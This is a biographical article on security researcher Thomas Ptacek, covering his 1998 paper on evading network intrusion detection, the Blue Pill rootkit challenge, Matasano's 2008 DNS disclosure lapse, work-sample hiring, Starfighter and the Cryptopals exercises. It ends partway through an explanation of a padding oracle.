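# Thomas Ptacek: a career in security research, consulting and software, 1995 to 2026

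## Secure Networks and the 1998 paper on defeating intrusion detection

Thomas H. Ptacek (online "tptacek" and "tqbf") is an American security researcher and software developer who has worked in software security since 1995. In the late 1990s he was a developer at Secure Networks Inc., which Network Associates bought in 1998. Patents then link him to Arbor Networks. In 2005 he founded the consultancy Matasano Security with Dave Goldsmith and Jeremy Rauch. He stayed on after NCC Group acquired it, according to his speaker biography for the Black Hat security conference. The hiring company Starfighter and the security firm Latacora followed in the second half of the 2010s. By July 2021 he was a developer at Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, and in 2026 he published a forecast about vulnerability research.

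Ptacek's first well-known work was vulnerability research on intrusion detection systems (IDSs), which watch a network or computer for signs of attack and raise an alarm. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker make it do something its owner did not allow. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Vulnerability research means finding vulnerabilities and showing that an attacker could exploit them.

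### Secure Networks

Secure Networks was a small company whose main product, Ballista, scanned customers' networks for security holes. In May 1998 Network Associates, formed by the merger of McAfee Associates and Network General, agreed to buy Secure Networks. Tech Monitor reported that the company had 25 people, that the price was roughly $25m in stock, and that the scanner was the main reason for the purchase. InternetNews' *Network Associates Acquires Secure Networks* reported that the companies had not disclosed terms. Ballista became CyberCop Scanner.

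In *Thomas H. Ptacek*, a short biography he last updated in July 2021, Ptacek describes himself as "a member of the industry's first commercial vulnerability research lab". This is a former employee's claim, and it is hard to check whether the lab was the first. The research is well documented. Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, recalls that Secure Networks published an advisory in February 1997 on a network spoofing attack he had found. Black Hat (1998), in its conference programme, credited Ptacek's team with discovering vulnerabilities in Windows NT, Solaris, a leading firewall, and core Internet software such as BIND and Apache. But the same programme lists another speaker, Dominique Brezinski, who had earlier worked at a competitor, Internet Security Systems (ISS), finding new Windows NT vulnerabilities. Whether Secure Networks came first probably depends on what counts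 as a lab.

### What a passive monitor cannot know

Ptacek and Timothy Newsham, his colleague at Secure Networks, set out to show in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998) that the network intrusion detection products then on sale had a flaw in their basic design.

Those products worked passively. They copied every packet (a small unit of data sent over the Internet) that crossed the network, put the packets back in order, and searched them for strings that marked known attacks. One such string was "phf", the name of a script on Unix web servers that an attacker could try to use to break into the machine. A request like "GET /cgi-bin/phf?" would set off the alarm.

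A packet's effect depends on how the receiving machine handles it, but the intrusion detection system (IDS) runs on a different machine, often at a different point on the network. The target may have run out of memory and dropped the packet, or rejected it for a bad checksum, a number used to detect damaged data. Or the packet may never have arrived. Every packet carries a "time to live", a counter that each router reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter runs out. If the IDS is a few routers ahead of the target, an attacker can set the counter so that a packet reaches the IDS but not the target. An IDS without a map of the network cannot detect this. Ptacek and Newsham list nine ambiguities of this kind. Six depend on the target's operating system, two on the layout of the network and one on how the target's owner has configured it.

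Their other argument is that a passive monitor "fails open", meaning that if it stops working, the network keeps running and the attacker can continue unwatched. A good firewall "fails closed", so no traffic gets through if it crashes. A passive monitor is also easy to overload, because it must track the connections of all the machines it watches, while each of those machines handles only its own. Many systems, for instance, kept incoming packet fragments in a simple list and searched it from the start each time a new one arrived. An attacker who sent a flood of tiny fragments could make the searches long enough to exhaust the processor.

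Some products also reacted to an attack by blocking the address it seemed to come from. Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker could forge packets that seemed to come from a site's own name servers and make the IDS cut off the network it protected. When Network Associates announced its purchase of their employer a few months later, it promised to combine its firewall and intrusion detection products for "active response", InternetNews reported.

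### Insertion, evasion and overlap

In an insertion attack, the IDS accepts a packet that the target rejects. For example, an attacker can send the phf request one character at a time and mix in packets that carry extra characters and have bad checksums. The web server discards the extra packets and receives "GET /cgi-bin/phf?". An IDS that does not verify checksums keeps them. In Ptacek and Newsham's example, it reconstructs "GET /cgi-bin/pleasedontdetecttthisforme?", which doesn't match a search for "phf".

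In an evasion attack, the target accepts a packet that the IDS rejects or misses. The attacker puts some of the request's characters into such packets, so the IDS reconstructs only "GET /gin/f" while the server again receives the whole attack.

Making an IDS stricter can prevent insertion, which works when the IDS is laxer than the target, but an IDS stricter than the target is open to evasion. To prevent both, the IDS has to match the target's behavior exactly, and that behavior varies from one target to another.

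Ptacek and Newsham concede that an attacker can rarely add and remove single characters so freely. A more practical attack targets a lower level, where the receiver reassembles data sent in pieces. The Internet Protocol (IP) lets machines break a packet into fragments, each marked with its position in the original. TCP, the protocol on top of IP that carries web requests, also numbers its pieces, called segments. A sender can transmit two pieces that cover the same position with different contents, and operating systems differed in which contents they kept. In the table, a "forward overlap" means that the piece arriving later starts at an earlier position and extends into the older piece.

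| Operating system | Overlapping IP fragments | Overlapping TCP segments |
|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | Always keeps old data | Always keeps old data |
| Solaris 2.6 | Always keeps old data | Takes new data on forward overlap |
| Linux | Takes new data on forward overlap | Takes new data on forward overlap |
| HP-UX 9.01 | Takes new data on forward overlap | Takes new data on forward overlap |
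| Irix 5.3 | Takes new data on forward overlap | Takes new data on forward overlap |
| 4.4BSD (for TCP, its descendant FreeBSD 2.2) | Takes new data on forward overlap | Takes new data on forward overlap |
| AIX 3.25 | Not listed | Takes new data on forward overlap |

One of their test scripts used this by sending the phf request in fragments with "GET" changed to "SNI", the initials of Secure Networks, and then sending a forward-overlapping fragment that restored "GET". A FreeBSD machine reassembles the working attack, while a Windows NT machine, according to the table, would keep "SNI" and receive a meaningless request. An IDS that guards both has to know which operating system each machine runs, and for Solaris it needs one rule for fragments and another for segments.

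### The tests

To find candidate attacks, Ptacek and Newsham read the source code of 4.4BSD Unix and noted each place where it discards incoming packets. The main IP routine in FreeBSD 2.2 has eleven such places. If an IDS accepts a packet that the receiving system would discard, an insertion attack may be possible.

They then wrote 27 scripted tests, including two baselines to confirm that the product was running and recognised the attack. The scripts, written in CASL, a packet-forging language that Secure Networks had developed, sent variations of the phf request to a target running FreeBSD 2.2. As a control, a small program on the target printed whatever the machine's network software delivered to it. The IDS should have raised an alarm when the target received the request and stayed silent otherwise. When a product missed an attack, the two restarted it and repeated the test several times.

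The tests covered RealSecure from ISS, NetRanger from WheelGroup, SessionWall-3 from AbirNet, and NFR from Network Flight Recorder. The table gives some of the results.

| What the script sent | Correct response | RealSecure | NetRanger | SessionWall-3 | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in IP fragments (seven tests) | Alarm | 0 of 7 correct | 0 of 6 correct | 0 of 7 correct | 0 of 7 correct |
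| Request in TCP segments, one out of order | Alarm | Missed | Missed | Missed | Alarm |
| Request mixed with fake connection-opening packets | Alarm | Alarm | Not run | Missed | Missed |
| Request inside the connection-opening packet | Alarm | Alarm | Missed | Missed | Alarm |
| Request in packets the target discards (three tests named "insert") | Silence | 0 of 3 correct | 1 of 2 correct | 3 of 3 correct | 0 of 3 correct |

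No product detected the attack in any fragmentation test that was run, even the simplest, in which the fragments arrived in order with no overlap. The products failed at a more basic level than the theory required, before differences between operating systems could matter. NFR came closest. In a separate trial, its engine reassembled a fragmented packet, but it could not match patterns in a TCP stream that arrived in fragments. The out-of-order result is almost as bad, since segments arrive out of order on the Internet every day without an attacker.

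These numbers call for caution for several reasons. NetRanger came only with expensive hardware, so Ptacek and Newsham had to test a customer's copy over the Internet and could not run seven of the tests. The version of NFR they tested was a beta, and NFR was strictly a monitoring engine from which a user could build an IDS. They warn against reading the results as scores, because a single bug can make a product fail a whole group of tests. Secure Networks also had a commercial interest, since it competed in scanners with ISS, the maker of RealSecure. Scripted tests that others can repeat are a fair answer to that concern, and the two said they intended to release theirs.

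The paper also contradicts itself in places. In their commentary, Ptacek and Newsham write that RealSecure never detected an attack when duplicate segments were present, and that SessionWall-3 and NFR mishandled overlapping TCP segments. But their results table marks all three products correct on the tests of duplicate and overlapping segments.

A larger discrepancy is in the abstract, where they state that all the systems were vulnerable "to each of our attacks". This is wrong for individual tests, because SessionWall-3 responded correctly to all three tests named "insert". It verified the IP and TCP checksums, and it ignored data in packets without the acknowledgement flag that ordinary data packets carry. The statement is more accurate if "attacks" means classes of attack. SessionWall-3 accepted fake connection-opening packets that the target ignored and lost track of the real connection,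 which fits the definition of insertion, and it missed every fragmented request, which is evasion. But none of the 27 tests tried to overload or crash a product, so for denial of service the claim rests only on the argument about passive monitors.

In public, Ptacek made a more modest claim, which the tests easily support. He told InternetNews, in *Report Uncovers Flaws in Network Intrusion Detection*, that "network IDS is an immature technology" and that nobody should rely on it where security was critical.

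### Paxson's parallel work and the response

Vern Paxson of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reached much of this independently. His paper on Bro, an IDS he had built, appeared in the same month and described several of the same attacks. Ptacek and Newsham acknowledge this, cite him for the time-to-live trick, and say that his paper contained many attacks they had missed. A later survey by Cheng, Lin and colleagues credits Ptacek and Newsham with introducing evasion techniques, though by Ptacek and Newsham's own account Paxson deserves some of that credit.

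Paxson also worked on a remedy. In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) proposed a "traffic normaliser", a device that sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites it so that only one interpretation remains. If two fragments overlap, for example, a normaliser can pass on a single version, so that the IDS and the target receive the same data. Their program, norm, processed 100,000 packets a second in memory, which suggested that a version built into an operating system could keep up with a 100-megabit link. They also noted that the more a normaliser cleans up, the more it must store about each connection, the more it slows traffic, and the more it alters how the two ends communicate. In 2002 a contributor to the mailing list for Snort, an open-source IDS, called such devices a good intermediate solution that had not been widely deployed.

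Snort's developers took another approach, called target-based reassembly, in which the IDS is configured with the operating system of each protected machine and resolves overlaps the same way that system does. They announced a new fragment engine, frag3, on the Snort mailing list in 2004 and thanked Paxson and Umesh Shankar for the framework. An employee of Sourcefire, the company behind Snort, explained in a post as mwatchinski (2006) that an operator could set the policy separately for each IP address. In its patent on the method, *Device, system and method for analysis of fragments in a fragment train*, Sourcefire called the 1998 paper "landmark".

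A 2007 post to the IDS mailing list adds two options. The IDS can split its analysis to follow each possible interpretation, which the writer considered fundamentally limited, or the target can report to the IDS in real time. Real-time reporting is close to what Ptacek and Newsham had asked for, a second source of information about which packets the target accepted.

By the mid-2000s, the 1998 attacks were routine. In *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly*, Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi noted that a tool called FragRoute implemented them and standard product tests included them. The three also thought that full reassembly would become too demanding at speeds above 10 gigabits a second.

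In *Overlapping data in network protocols* (2025), Aubard, Mazel and colleagues checked whether the repairs had held. They compared three current intrusion detection systems (IDSs) with recent versions of Windows, Linux, Solaris and the BSD family, using all nine ways two pieces of data can overlap. The figures are the share of cases in which the IDS and the host reassembled the data differently.

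| Protocol | Suricata | Snort | Zeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 fragments | 22% | 11% | 25% |
| IPv6 fragments | 25% | 17% | 78% |
| TCP segments | 3% | 3% | 31% |

Suricata and Snort let the operator assign a policy to each host, while Zeek, formerly Paxson's Bro, applies one policy to every host. The target-based approach has almost eliminated differences between how the detector and the host reassemble TCP traffic, but not IP fragments. This is partly because Windows and Linux have changed how they handle overlapping IPv4 fragments since the 2005 study from which Snort and Suricata took their policies. Aubard and colleagues also find the 1998 paper incomplete. It treats each packet as accepted or rejected whole, although a machine may keep only part of one, and its tests covered two of the nine kinds of overlap.

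The same group then tested three overlapping pieces at once. In *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data*, Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025) found 15 different behaviours among 23 implementations and eight errors, some of them in Suricata and Snort. Rules learned from pairs predicted how only 25 of 61 protocol stacks handled triplets, so an IDS that handles every pair correctly can still get triplets wrong. Oprea (2025) tested 720 sequences of overlapping IPv6 fragments for a thesis and also found openings for evasion.

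The 1998 diagnosis therefore still applies to IP fragments, though its practical importance is harder to judge. The attacker's payload has to be unencrypted, which rules out much modern traffic. But Aubard and colleagues point out that overlaps while an encrypted connection is being set up can still corrupt the IDS's record of the certificates exchanged.

### 1998 to 2005

There is little public record of Ptacek's work between the sale of Secure Networks and the founding of Matasano. On 30 July 1998 he spoke at Black Hat on defeating network intrusion detection, and the programme still listed Secure Networks as his employer.

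Patents are the best evidence of his work after that. Patent Leaderboard's *Thomas Henry Ptacek* lists five. Two, issued in 2002 and 2003, cover CASL and its use in security audits, with Newsham and Oliver Friedrichs as co-inventors. The other three belong to Arbor Networks, a company that sold defences against denial-of-service attacks. One, with Douglas Song and Jose Nazario, is for limiting the spread of self-propagating attack code through a network, and two, with Song and Douglas Orr, are for generating security policy from records of who has logged in. The Arbor patents were issued between 2009 and 2015, after he had co-founded Matasano, so they don't show when he worked at Arbor. His own biography doesn't mention Arbor, but Tenable's *Interview with Thomas Ptacek*, from his Matasano years, mentions a background in detecting network anomalies and distributed denial-of-service attacks,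 which is consistent with work at Arbor.

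## Matasano Security, hiring by work sample, and Starfighter

In Hacker News' *The Hiring Post* (2015), a forum discussion of his essay of that name, Ptacek wrote that he had been a full-time software developer from 1997 to 2005, first on boxed software for Windows and Unix, then on appliances that large Internet providers installed. The appliance work fits the Arbor patents. In 2005 he founded Matasano Security with Goldsmith and Rauch, and moved from developing software to finding security flaws in it for clients.

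Matasano sold penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a client's software or network with the client's permission, then report the vulnerabilities to fix. Its testers also reviewed source code and did reverse engineering, which means working out how a program behaves without its source. In *Starfighter, Summer 2015*, Erin Ptacek (2015) recalls getting a new puzzle every week during her years as a tester there. She had to work out which flaws mattered to each client, because a vulnerability that was severe in an online bank might matter little in a sales database, and then design the tests under time pressure. She once took down a $50,000 server for 24 hours with a single packet.

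Outside its client work, Matasano made the security news in two successive summers.

### The Blue Pill challenge

A rootkit is malicious software that hides its presence on a computer. At Black Hat in 2006, the researcher Joanna Rutkowska presented a rootkit called Blue Pill, which used processor features meant for running virtual machines. It inserted a thin hypervisor, the layer of software that controls virtual machines, between the hardware and the running operating system. Antivirus software runs inside the operating system, so it would then receive only what the hypervisor let through. Rutkowska called the method "100% undetectable".

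Ptacek, Nate Lawson of Root Labs and Peter Ferrie of Symantec thought that was impossible. A hypervisor has to interrupt the operating system to stay in control, and each interruption takes processor time and leaves traces in the hardware. It can falsify the clock the operating system reads, but to stay hidden it would have to falsify every other measure of time and activity and keep them all consistent. The three looked for measures it could not falsify. A news report of their later talk, *An antidote for Blue Pill* (2007), lists three approaches: side channels (indirect traces, such as timing), a different vantage point on the machine, and counters of performance events.

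eWeek's *Researchers Blue Pill Rootkit Detectable* reports that on 27 June 2007 Ptacek publicly invited Rutkowska to a test at that summer's Black Hat. He wanted only the access that any antivirus program would get. In the proposed test, according to Dark Reading's *Swallow This*, Rutkowska would secretly infect one of two laptops, and the challengers' software would have to identify the infected one.

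Rutkowska accepted on several conditions. She asked for five laptops instead of two, because a blind guess between two is right half the time. Each would be infected or clean at random, with at least one of each, which leaves 30 combinations and a 3% chance of guessing all five. The detector had to work without human help, and it would lose if it crashed a machine or tied up the processor for more than about a second. Her last condition was payment for further development, since her former employer owned the original Blue Pill and her replacement for it was a two-month-old prototype. In Dark Reading's *Hacker Smackdown*, she estimated that two people would need six months of full-time work to make it good enough to win, at about $200 an hour each, which comes to $416,000 at 40 hours a week.

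She had already put in four person-months and wanted twelve more, while the challengers had spent about one on their detector. Virus Bulletin's *Challenge Blue Pill* (2007) reported that they used her estimate to claim they were ahead by 16 to 1. The ratio leaves out the work that would follow if a rootkit's author studied the detector and adapted, so the argument is good only if a detector keeps working once somebody has written it.

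The two sides were also arguing about different claims. Errata Security's *The Purple Pill?* (2007) pointed out that Rutkowska had already conceded Blue Pill was detectable in a laboratory. She now claimed that vendors would be unable to ship a product that detected it.

The contest never took place, and on 1 August both sides gave talks at Black Hat instead. The challengers demonstrated a detection tool called Samsara and were ready to release it, according to Dark Reading's *Tool Roots Out Virtualized Rootkits*. But Ptacek acknowledged that they had worked on detecting Vitriol, a similar rootkit by Dino Dai Zovi of Matasano, because Rutkowska had declined to supply any Blue Pill code. Vaas (2007), in *Time to Take Your Blue Pill*, reported that Rutkowska closed the day by telling her audience that the game was not over, and that she put her code online for anyone to download. Her company,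 Invisible Things Lab (2007), objected in its slides that her critics had detected virtualization and not Blue Pill. That is a real difficulty, since many computers run under a hypervisor for ordinary reasons, so a detector that finds one still has to determine whether it is malicious.

Ferrie later wrote that Rutkowska "had declined" to prove her claim. Softpedia's *Not even the Blue Pill*, which quotes him, says that she accepted but the two sides could not agree on terms. That account fits the reports from the time better. The challengers were probably right that "100%" was too strong, given what Rutkowska had conceded, but the talks did not settle whether their tool could have picked out Blue Pill on an ordinary machine.

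### The DNS disclosure

The second episode reflected badly on Matasano. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a penetration tester at the security firm IOActive, found a practical way to make DNS servers store false addresses, which would let an attacker send a site's visitors to a machine the attacker chose.

When a DNS server looks up a name, it accepts the first reply that carries the right transaction number, one of 65,536. An attacker can send forged replies with guessed numbers. Before Kaminsky, an attacker who failed had to wait to try again, because the server stored the true answer and did not ask again for some time. In his attack, the attacker asks the server for a series of names that don't exist, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. Each name gives the attacker another chance to answer first,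 and the forged replies carry extra data that redirects the real site. The patch made servers send their queries from random ports, which gave the attacker a second number to guess and multiplied the possibilities by roughly 16,000. It made the attack much harder but did not remove the underlying flaw.

Kaminsky and the main software makers met in secret at Microsoft in March and agreed to release their patches together on 8 July. He then asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days, to give companies time to install the patches, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*. Linux Journal's *Details of DNS Glitch Slip into the Wild* names Ptacek among those who suspected that Kaminsky was rehashing an old bug. Kaminsky briefed Ptacek and several others in exchange for a promise of silence, according to a Register report quoted by CGISecurity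 (2008).

On 21 July the reverse engineer Halvar Flake published a guess at the flaw. A post on Matasano's blog then announced that "the cat is out of the bag" and that Flake had figured it out. eWeek described the post as a confirmation, but it seems to have gone further. *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008), a mailing-list message from the same day, called Flake's guess close but incomplete and reported that Matasano had supplied the missing details. Matasano soon took the post down, but news readers had already saved copies. The details had become public after 13 days instead of 30.

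Ptacek apologised that day in a statement that CircleID's *DNS Flaw Leaked Prior to Set Date* reproduced. "We dropped the ball here," he wrote, attributing the post to an error. According to Linux Journal, he explained that the company had written the post in advance, for use once Kaminsky or someone else disclosed the flaw, and had published it by accident. The mailing-list poster had guessed as much within hours.

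CGISecurity accused Ptacek of violating the trust of someone he knew. In *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, a contributor to a mailing list for DNS operators called the post "negligent at best" and argued that the apology added to the harm because it told attackers which of the many guesses was correct. Kaminsky urged everyone to patch that day, even if it meant staying late. *Details of DNS Flaw Leaked* (Zetter, 2008) reported that HD Moore, who created the attack toolkit Metasploit, expected a working exploit within the day. By 24 July, Kaminsky was saying that he did not want to go over who had said what and when, according to *Kaminsky (finally) provides DNS flaw details* (Vamosi, 2008).

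In Matasano's defence, the secret was already getting out and might have lasted only a few more days. *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008) reported that researchers had largely ignored the request not to speculate, and Flake had come close to guessing the flaw. But the operators' complaint seems right on one point, because an outsider's guess is much less useful to an attacker than an explanation from a firm that Kaminsky had briefed.

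### The sale to NCC Group

Neither episode seems to have hurt the business for long. On 2 August 2012 NCC Group (2012), a British company that sold security testing and software escrow, announced that it had bought Matasano for up to £8.4m ($13.0m) in cash. It paid £4.2m at once, and the other half depended on performance targets over the next 24 months. Matasano's revenue in the year to 30 June 2012 was $5.0m, so the maximum price was 2.6 times annual revenue and the guaranteed part about 1.3 times. Lennon reports in *Matasano Security Acquired by NCC Group for $13 Million* that the firm had offices in New York, Chicago and Mountain View and 29 employees, all of whom expected to keep their jobs.

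In his biography, Ptacek describes Matasano before the sale as "one of the largest software security firms in the US". It had 29 people, which is small by most standards, but the description may be fair if it covers only independent consultancies that specialise in testing software. Firms in that field were small, and NCC Group was buying its eighth company in the area. The description would not be accurate if it included the security divisions of large technology or accounting companies. Nobody involved in the sale published a ranking that would settle the question.

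### Hiring by work sample

Testers who can also program well are hard to find, and Ptacek, who ran Matasano's recruiting, came to believe that interviews were keeping them out. In *The Hiring Post* (2015), he complains that interviewers make up their own questions, so nobody can compare the answers, and that they mark candidates on "passion" and "confidence", which he thinks programmers are unusually bad at judging. He included himself in this criticism on Hacker News, where he said that he used to have favourite trick questions and that he trusted his own interviewing least of all.

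Ptacek's main example is a programmer called Alex, who was shaking when they met for the interview. A few months into the job, Alex read a paper Ptacek had passed round about an attack on a digital signature scheme. Ptacek had not expected anyone to implement the attack, which needed advanced linear algebra and took four to six hours per trial run. Alex had a working exploit in two days. Nothing in his background had suggested he could do this, and Ptacek says Matasano could not have hired him a few years earlier, when it relied on résumés and interviews.

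Matasano replaced most of its interviewing with work-sample tests, in which candidates do a piece of the job. Ptacek wants such a test to closely resemble the real work, to be the same for every candidate, and to produce data and a grade instead of just a pass or fail. He rejects trial periods partly because each person on trial fixes different bugs.

One of Matasano's tests was a miniature electronic trading system, a couple of hundred lines of code that took a few hours to write. It used a binary protocol that Matasano had invented, so no off-the-shelf tool could attack it. Candidates had to capture the raw messages, work out their format and write their own code to find the flaws. They did this at home, in their own time, with technical support. Ptacek has also described a second test, built around a web application.

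The rest of the process was meant to prepare applicants for the tests. Every serious applicant first had a 30- to 45-minute call with a senior employee, who explained each stage. Newcomers to security got a study guide and about $80 worth of books, and could come back when they felt ready. Matasano kept three face-to-face interviews but scripted them, which the interviewers hated. It also dropped uninformative tests, including one that asked candidates to write a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program malformed input to make it fail. The staff found that they were never in a hurry to read the results.

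Ptacek reports that the time from introduction to decision fell from over a month to an average of two weeks, and that the team multiplied in size. He says nobody hired this way quit or lost their job from the time he took over recruiting until he left. He also says the trading test predicted performance better than any interview the firm had ever run.

These are one manager's recollections, without a head count, scores or a comparison group. Perfect retention is hard to interpret as evidence for the test, because if every hire worked out, there were no failures to predict. The test could still have separated good hires from excellent ones, but Ptacek gives no figures for that. Matasano also couldn't know how many of the people it turned away would have done well. On Hacker News, one reader asked whether the firm really believed it had solved a problem that researchers had studied for decades.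 A reply cited about 50 years of research in which work samples had outperformed interviews. That research supports the general method more than it supports Matasano's particular tests.

Many of the objections on Hacker News were about unpaid time. One programmer had completed several tests correctly without getting an interview, and calculated that at five to ten hours each, a job search could take 100 hours. He now refused them. Ptacek replies that his candidates spent about as much effort as before, with half of it moved from the office to their homes, and that the employer also gave up time for the opening call. This answers the complaint for Matasano but is less convincing for employers that copy only the test, and several of the complaints were about such employers. There is also a selection effect, because people with a job or little free time are the most likely to drop out, and they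 never appear in the results.

A commenter whose firm made embedded software raised the problem of cheating. The firm had set a 24-hour programming task and found that half the candidates could not explain the code they had submitted. Ptacek conceded that security tests are easy to cheat on, because the answer is a list of flaws that a friend could pass on in four minutes. He said Matasano had discovered no plagiarism in more than two years, which does not rule out undetected cases. A member of Matasano's staff acknowledged that the firm still sorted internship applicants by résumé, because hundreds applied within weeks.

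### Microcorruption

Patrick McKenzie, a software entrepreneur who later went into business with the Ptaceks, wrote on Product Hunt that Matasano had found it virtually impossible to hire enough people in the usual way until it created Microcorruption.

Microcorruption is a browser-based capture-the-flag game, or CTF, a security contest in which players break into systems set up for the purpose. Players open a series of electronic locks by finding flaws in their software, which runs on a simulated MSP430, a simple microcontroller. Ptacek wrote the simulator. The game shows the chip's memory and registers as each instruction executes, so a beginner can watch an attack work or fail.

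In *Announcing Starfighter* (2015), McKenzie describes beating an early level. The lock's code contained a buffer overflow: it copied input into a fixed space in memory without stopping at the end. Input that was too long for the space spilled into the neighbouring memory, where the chip kept the address to return to when the current function finished. McKenzie put his own instructions into memory he controlled and used the overflow to replace the return address with their location. When the function ended, the chip jumped to his code, and the lock opened. He had not used assembly language for 12 years, and the level took him hours. Ptacek commented that it was one of the easier levels.

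The game had an advantage over a résumé as a filter, because nobody could get far without having the skill or learning it on the way. It also cost Matasano nothing per applicant. But it shared the weakness of the take-home tests, probably to a greater degree, since it attracted people who enjoy puzzles and have free evenings.

### Starfighter

Ptacek's next company, Starfighter, was meant to use games to find programmers for work outside security too. He had left Matasano's new owner to work on hiring, and he, Erin Ptacek and McKenzie announced the company in March 2015, with McKenzie as chief executive. Erin Ptacek writes that they had considered running job interviews for other companies, but a giant game sounded like more fun.

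Playing would be free. Starfighter would watch how people played, the founders would examine the best solutions, and any interested player would get an introduction to an employer, ideally to someone senior. Starfighter would earn money as a contingency recruiter, charging the employer a percentage of a candidate's first-year salary only if the candidate took the job. The announcement called the science of hiring "settled" and promised employers more and better candidates than any channel they were using, with the stated goal of beating all those channels combined. A few clients had already signed up.

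The first game, Stockfighter, put players on a fictional Wall Street. McKenzie explains in *Designing and Building Stockfighter, Our Programming Game* (2015) that finance gave the founders an excuse to set almost any kind of engineering problem. It also avoided the fantasy and science-fiction settings that might put off good programmers who don't care for games, including his two co-founders. This at least partly addressed the worry about self-selection.

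Each player got a private copy of a simulated stock exchange and wrote programs, in any language, to trade on it against bots. McKenzie's exchange matched real orders against each other instead of inventing a price, as most such simulations do, so an offer could be gone by the time a player's order arrived. In the first level, the player had to buy 100 shares. In the last, the player had to identify which of 100 bots was trading on inside information, using only the exchange's public interface. Almost 100 people solved it, according to McKenzie (2016), in *Kalzumeus Software Year in Review 2016*. One, a mathematician, found the bot by four separate statistical methods. Another graphed all the trading histories in Excel and picked out the odd one by eye.

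A second set of levels was closer to Microcorruption. The player received a locked handheld trading device and had to subvert it. Erin Ptacek spent almost two months writing the simulator for its chip, an AVR, and Thomas Ptacek wrote a deliberately limited compiler. The AVR keeps programs and data in separate memories, so jumping to instructions hidden in the input, the trick that opened McKenzie's lock, doesn't work on it.

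In August 2015 McKenzie expected to launch Stockfighter within about three weeks, but it did not open to the public until December. Players liked it, and Stanley (2016), in *Stockfighter Review (no spoilers)*, called it the most addictive game he had ever played. He had put off trying it because he thought it was a tool for finding a job and he did not want a new one. His review points to a problem with the business, since a recruiter earns nothing from a skilled player who does not want to change jobs.

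The founders started on the recruiting side of Starfighter in January 2016, and by the end of the summer they had decided to close the company. In *I'm Joining Stripe to Work on Atlas* (2016), McKenzie wrote that they had shipped a great product but the business had not worked out, which he called "the oldest startup story". In his review of the year, he added only that the technical side succeeded and the business side did not get going in time. He withheld the details in line with his co-founders' wishes and wrote that Ptacek was preparing a fuller account.

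Judging by the dates, Starfighter may have failed because of timing and money. It spent most of its life building the game and had only about eight months to recruit, in a business that gets paid after a candidate has played, interviewed and accepted an offer. If so, its failure is little evidence of whether games can identify good programmers. McKenzie still thought years later that hiring engineers was "decisively broken". The Ptaceks went back to security and founded Latacora with Jeremy Rauch and Laurens Van Houtven.

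## Cryptopals, Latacora and "Cryptographic Right Answers"

Attackers usually get past encryption by exploiting mistakes in how programmers use a good cipher, and rarely by breaking the cipher itself. Much of Ptacek's work in the 2010s was about these mistakes. His work included Cryptopals, a series of exercises in which programmers break badly built encryption, and "Cryptographic Right Answers", a short list of what to use instead. By 2014 he was working on cryptographic and embedded software security in NCC Group's Chicago practice, according to Black Hat.

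A block cipher such as AES uses a secret key to scramble a block of fixed size (16 bytes for AES) so that it looks random to anyone without the key. A mode of operation is a method for applying the cipher to messages longer than one block. Message authentication lets the recipient detect changes to a message. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the message, and the recipient checks the tag. Authenticated encryption encrypts and authenticates a message in one operation.

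Both programmers and people who write standards can pick a sound cipher, mode and tag and still combine them wrongly. In version 1.0 of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, the sender computed the tag and then added padding to fill the last block, so the recipient had to examine the padding before it could check the tag. In 2002, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed how an attacker could use this kind of design to read encrypted messages without the key. His attack became one of the best-known Cryptopals exercises.

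### The exercises

Ptacek wrote Cryptopals with Sean Devlin, Alex Balducci and Marcin Wielgoszewski. On the site's front page, *Welcome to the challenges*, the four credit Nate Lawson, Ptacek's ally in the Blue Pill dispute, with teaching them nearly all they know about cryptography.

For several years Matasano ran the exercises by email. Maciej Ceglowski, the developer of the bookmarking site Pinboard, described the process in Pinboard's *The Matasano Crypto Challenges* (2013). A participant wrote to Matasano, received eight exercises, solved them in any programming language and sent back the code. Devlin then released the next eight. There were 48 exercises at the time, and Matasano asked people not to post the questions or answers. After the third set, Gmail started rejecting Ceglowski's solutions as malware. He called the challenges a teaching tool and a "baited hook", presumably because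 they also drew programmers to a firm that was short of testers.

Matasano put the first six sets online in August 2014, when Weis (2014) recommended them to a cryptography mailing list in *Matasano Crypto Challenges*. Two more followed, the last of which became public only in late March 2018, according to *Cryptopals Set 8* (1dotd4, 2020). Ptacek still counted seven sets in his 2021 biography. Devlin maintains all eight with NCC Group.

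The first set is a warm-up. Cryptopals' *Crypto Challenge Set 1* says that most of the exercises should take a couple of minutes, but adds that Alex needed two weeks for the set. Later sets cover random number generators, modes of operation, authentication codes and public-key cryptography. The eighth covers abstract algebra and elliptic curves, and Cryptopals gives "fair warning" that it is really tough.

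In most exercises the participant builds something and then breaks it. Cryptopals argues that programmers "know" cryptography is fragile but don't believe it in their gut, because very few have carried out the best attacks. It compares this to the early 1990s, when few programmers realised that miscounting a buffer could be a security problem, but adds that cryptography is harder than counting.

### A padding oracle, step by step

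In *Cryptopals*, Sohl (2021) works through exercise 17, which is Vaudenay's attack. The target is a server that uses AES in cipher block chaining (CBC) mode. Before encrypting each block of text, the sender XORs it with the previous encrypted block. XOR is a bitwise operation that cancels itself out when repeated, so the recipient recovers the text by decrypting a block and XORing the result with the previous encrypted block.

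If the message is one byte short of a full block, the sender pads it with a single byte with the value 1. If it is two bytes short, the sender adds two bytes with the value 2, and so on. The server checks this padding after decrypting and leaks whether it was valid. It may send a distinctive error message when the padding is invalid, or take slightly longer to respond when the padding is valid, because only then does it go on to process the message. Cryptographers call anything that leaks this fact a padding oracle.

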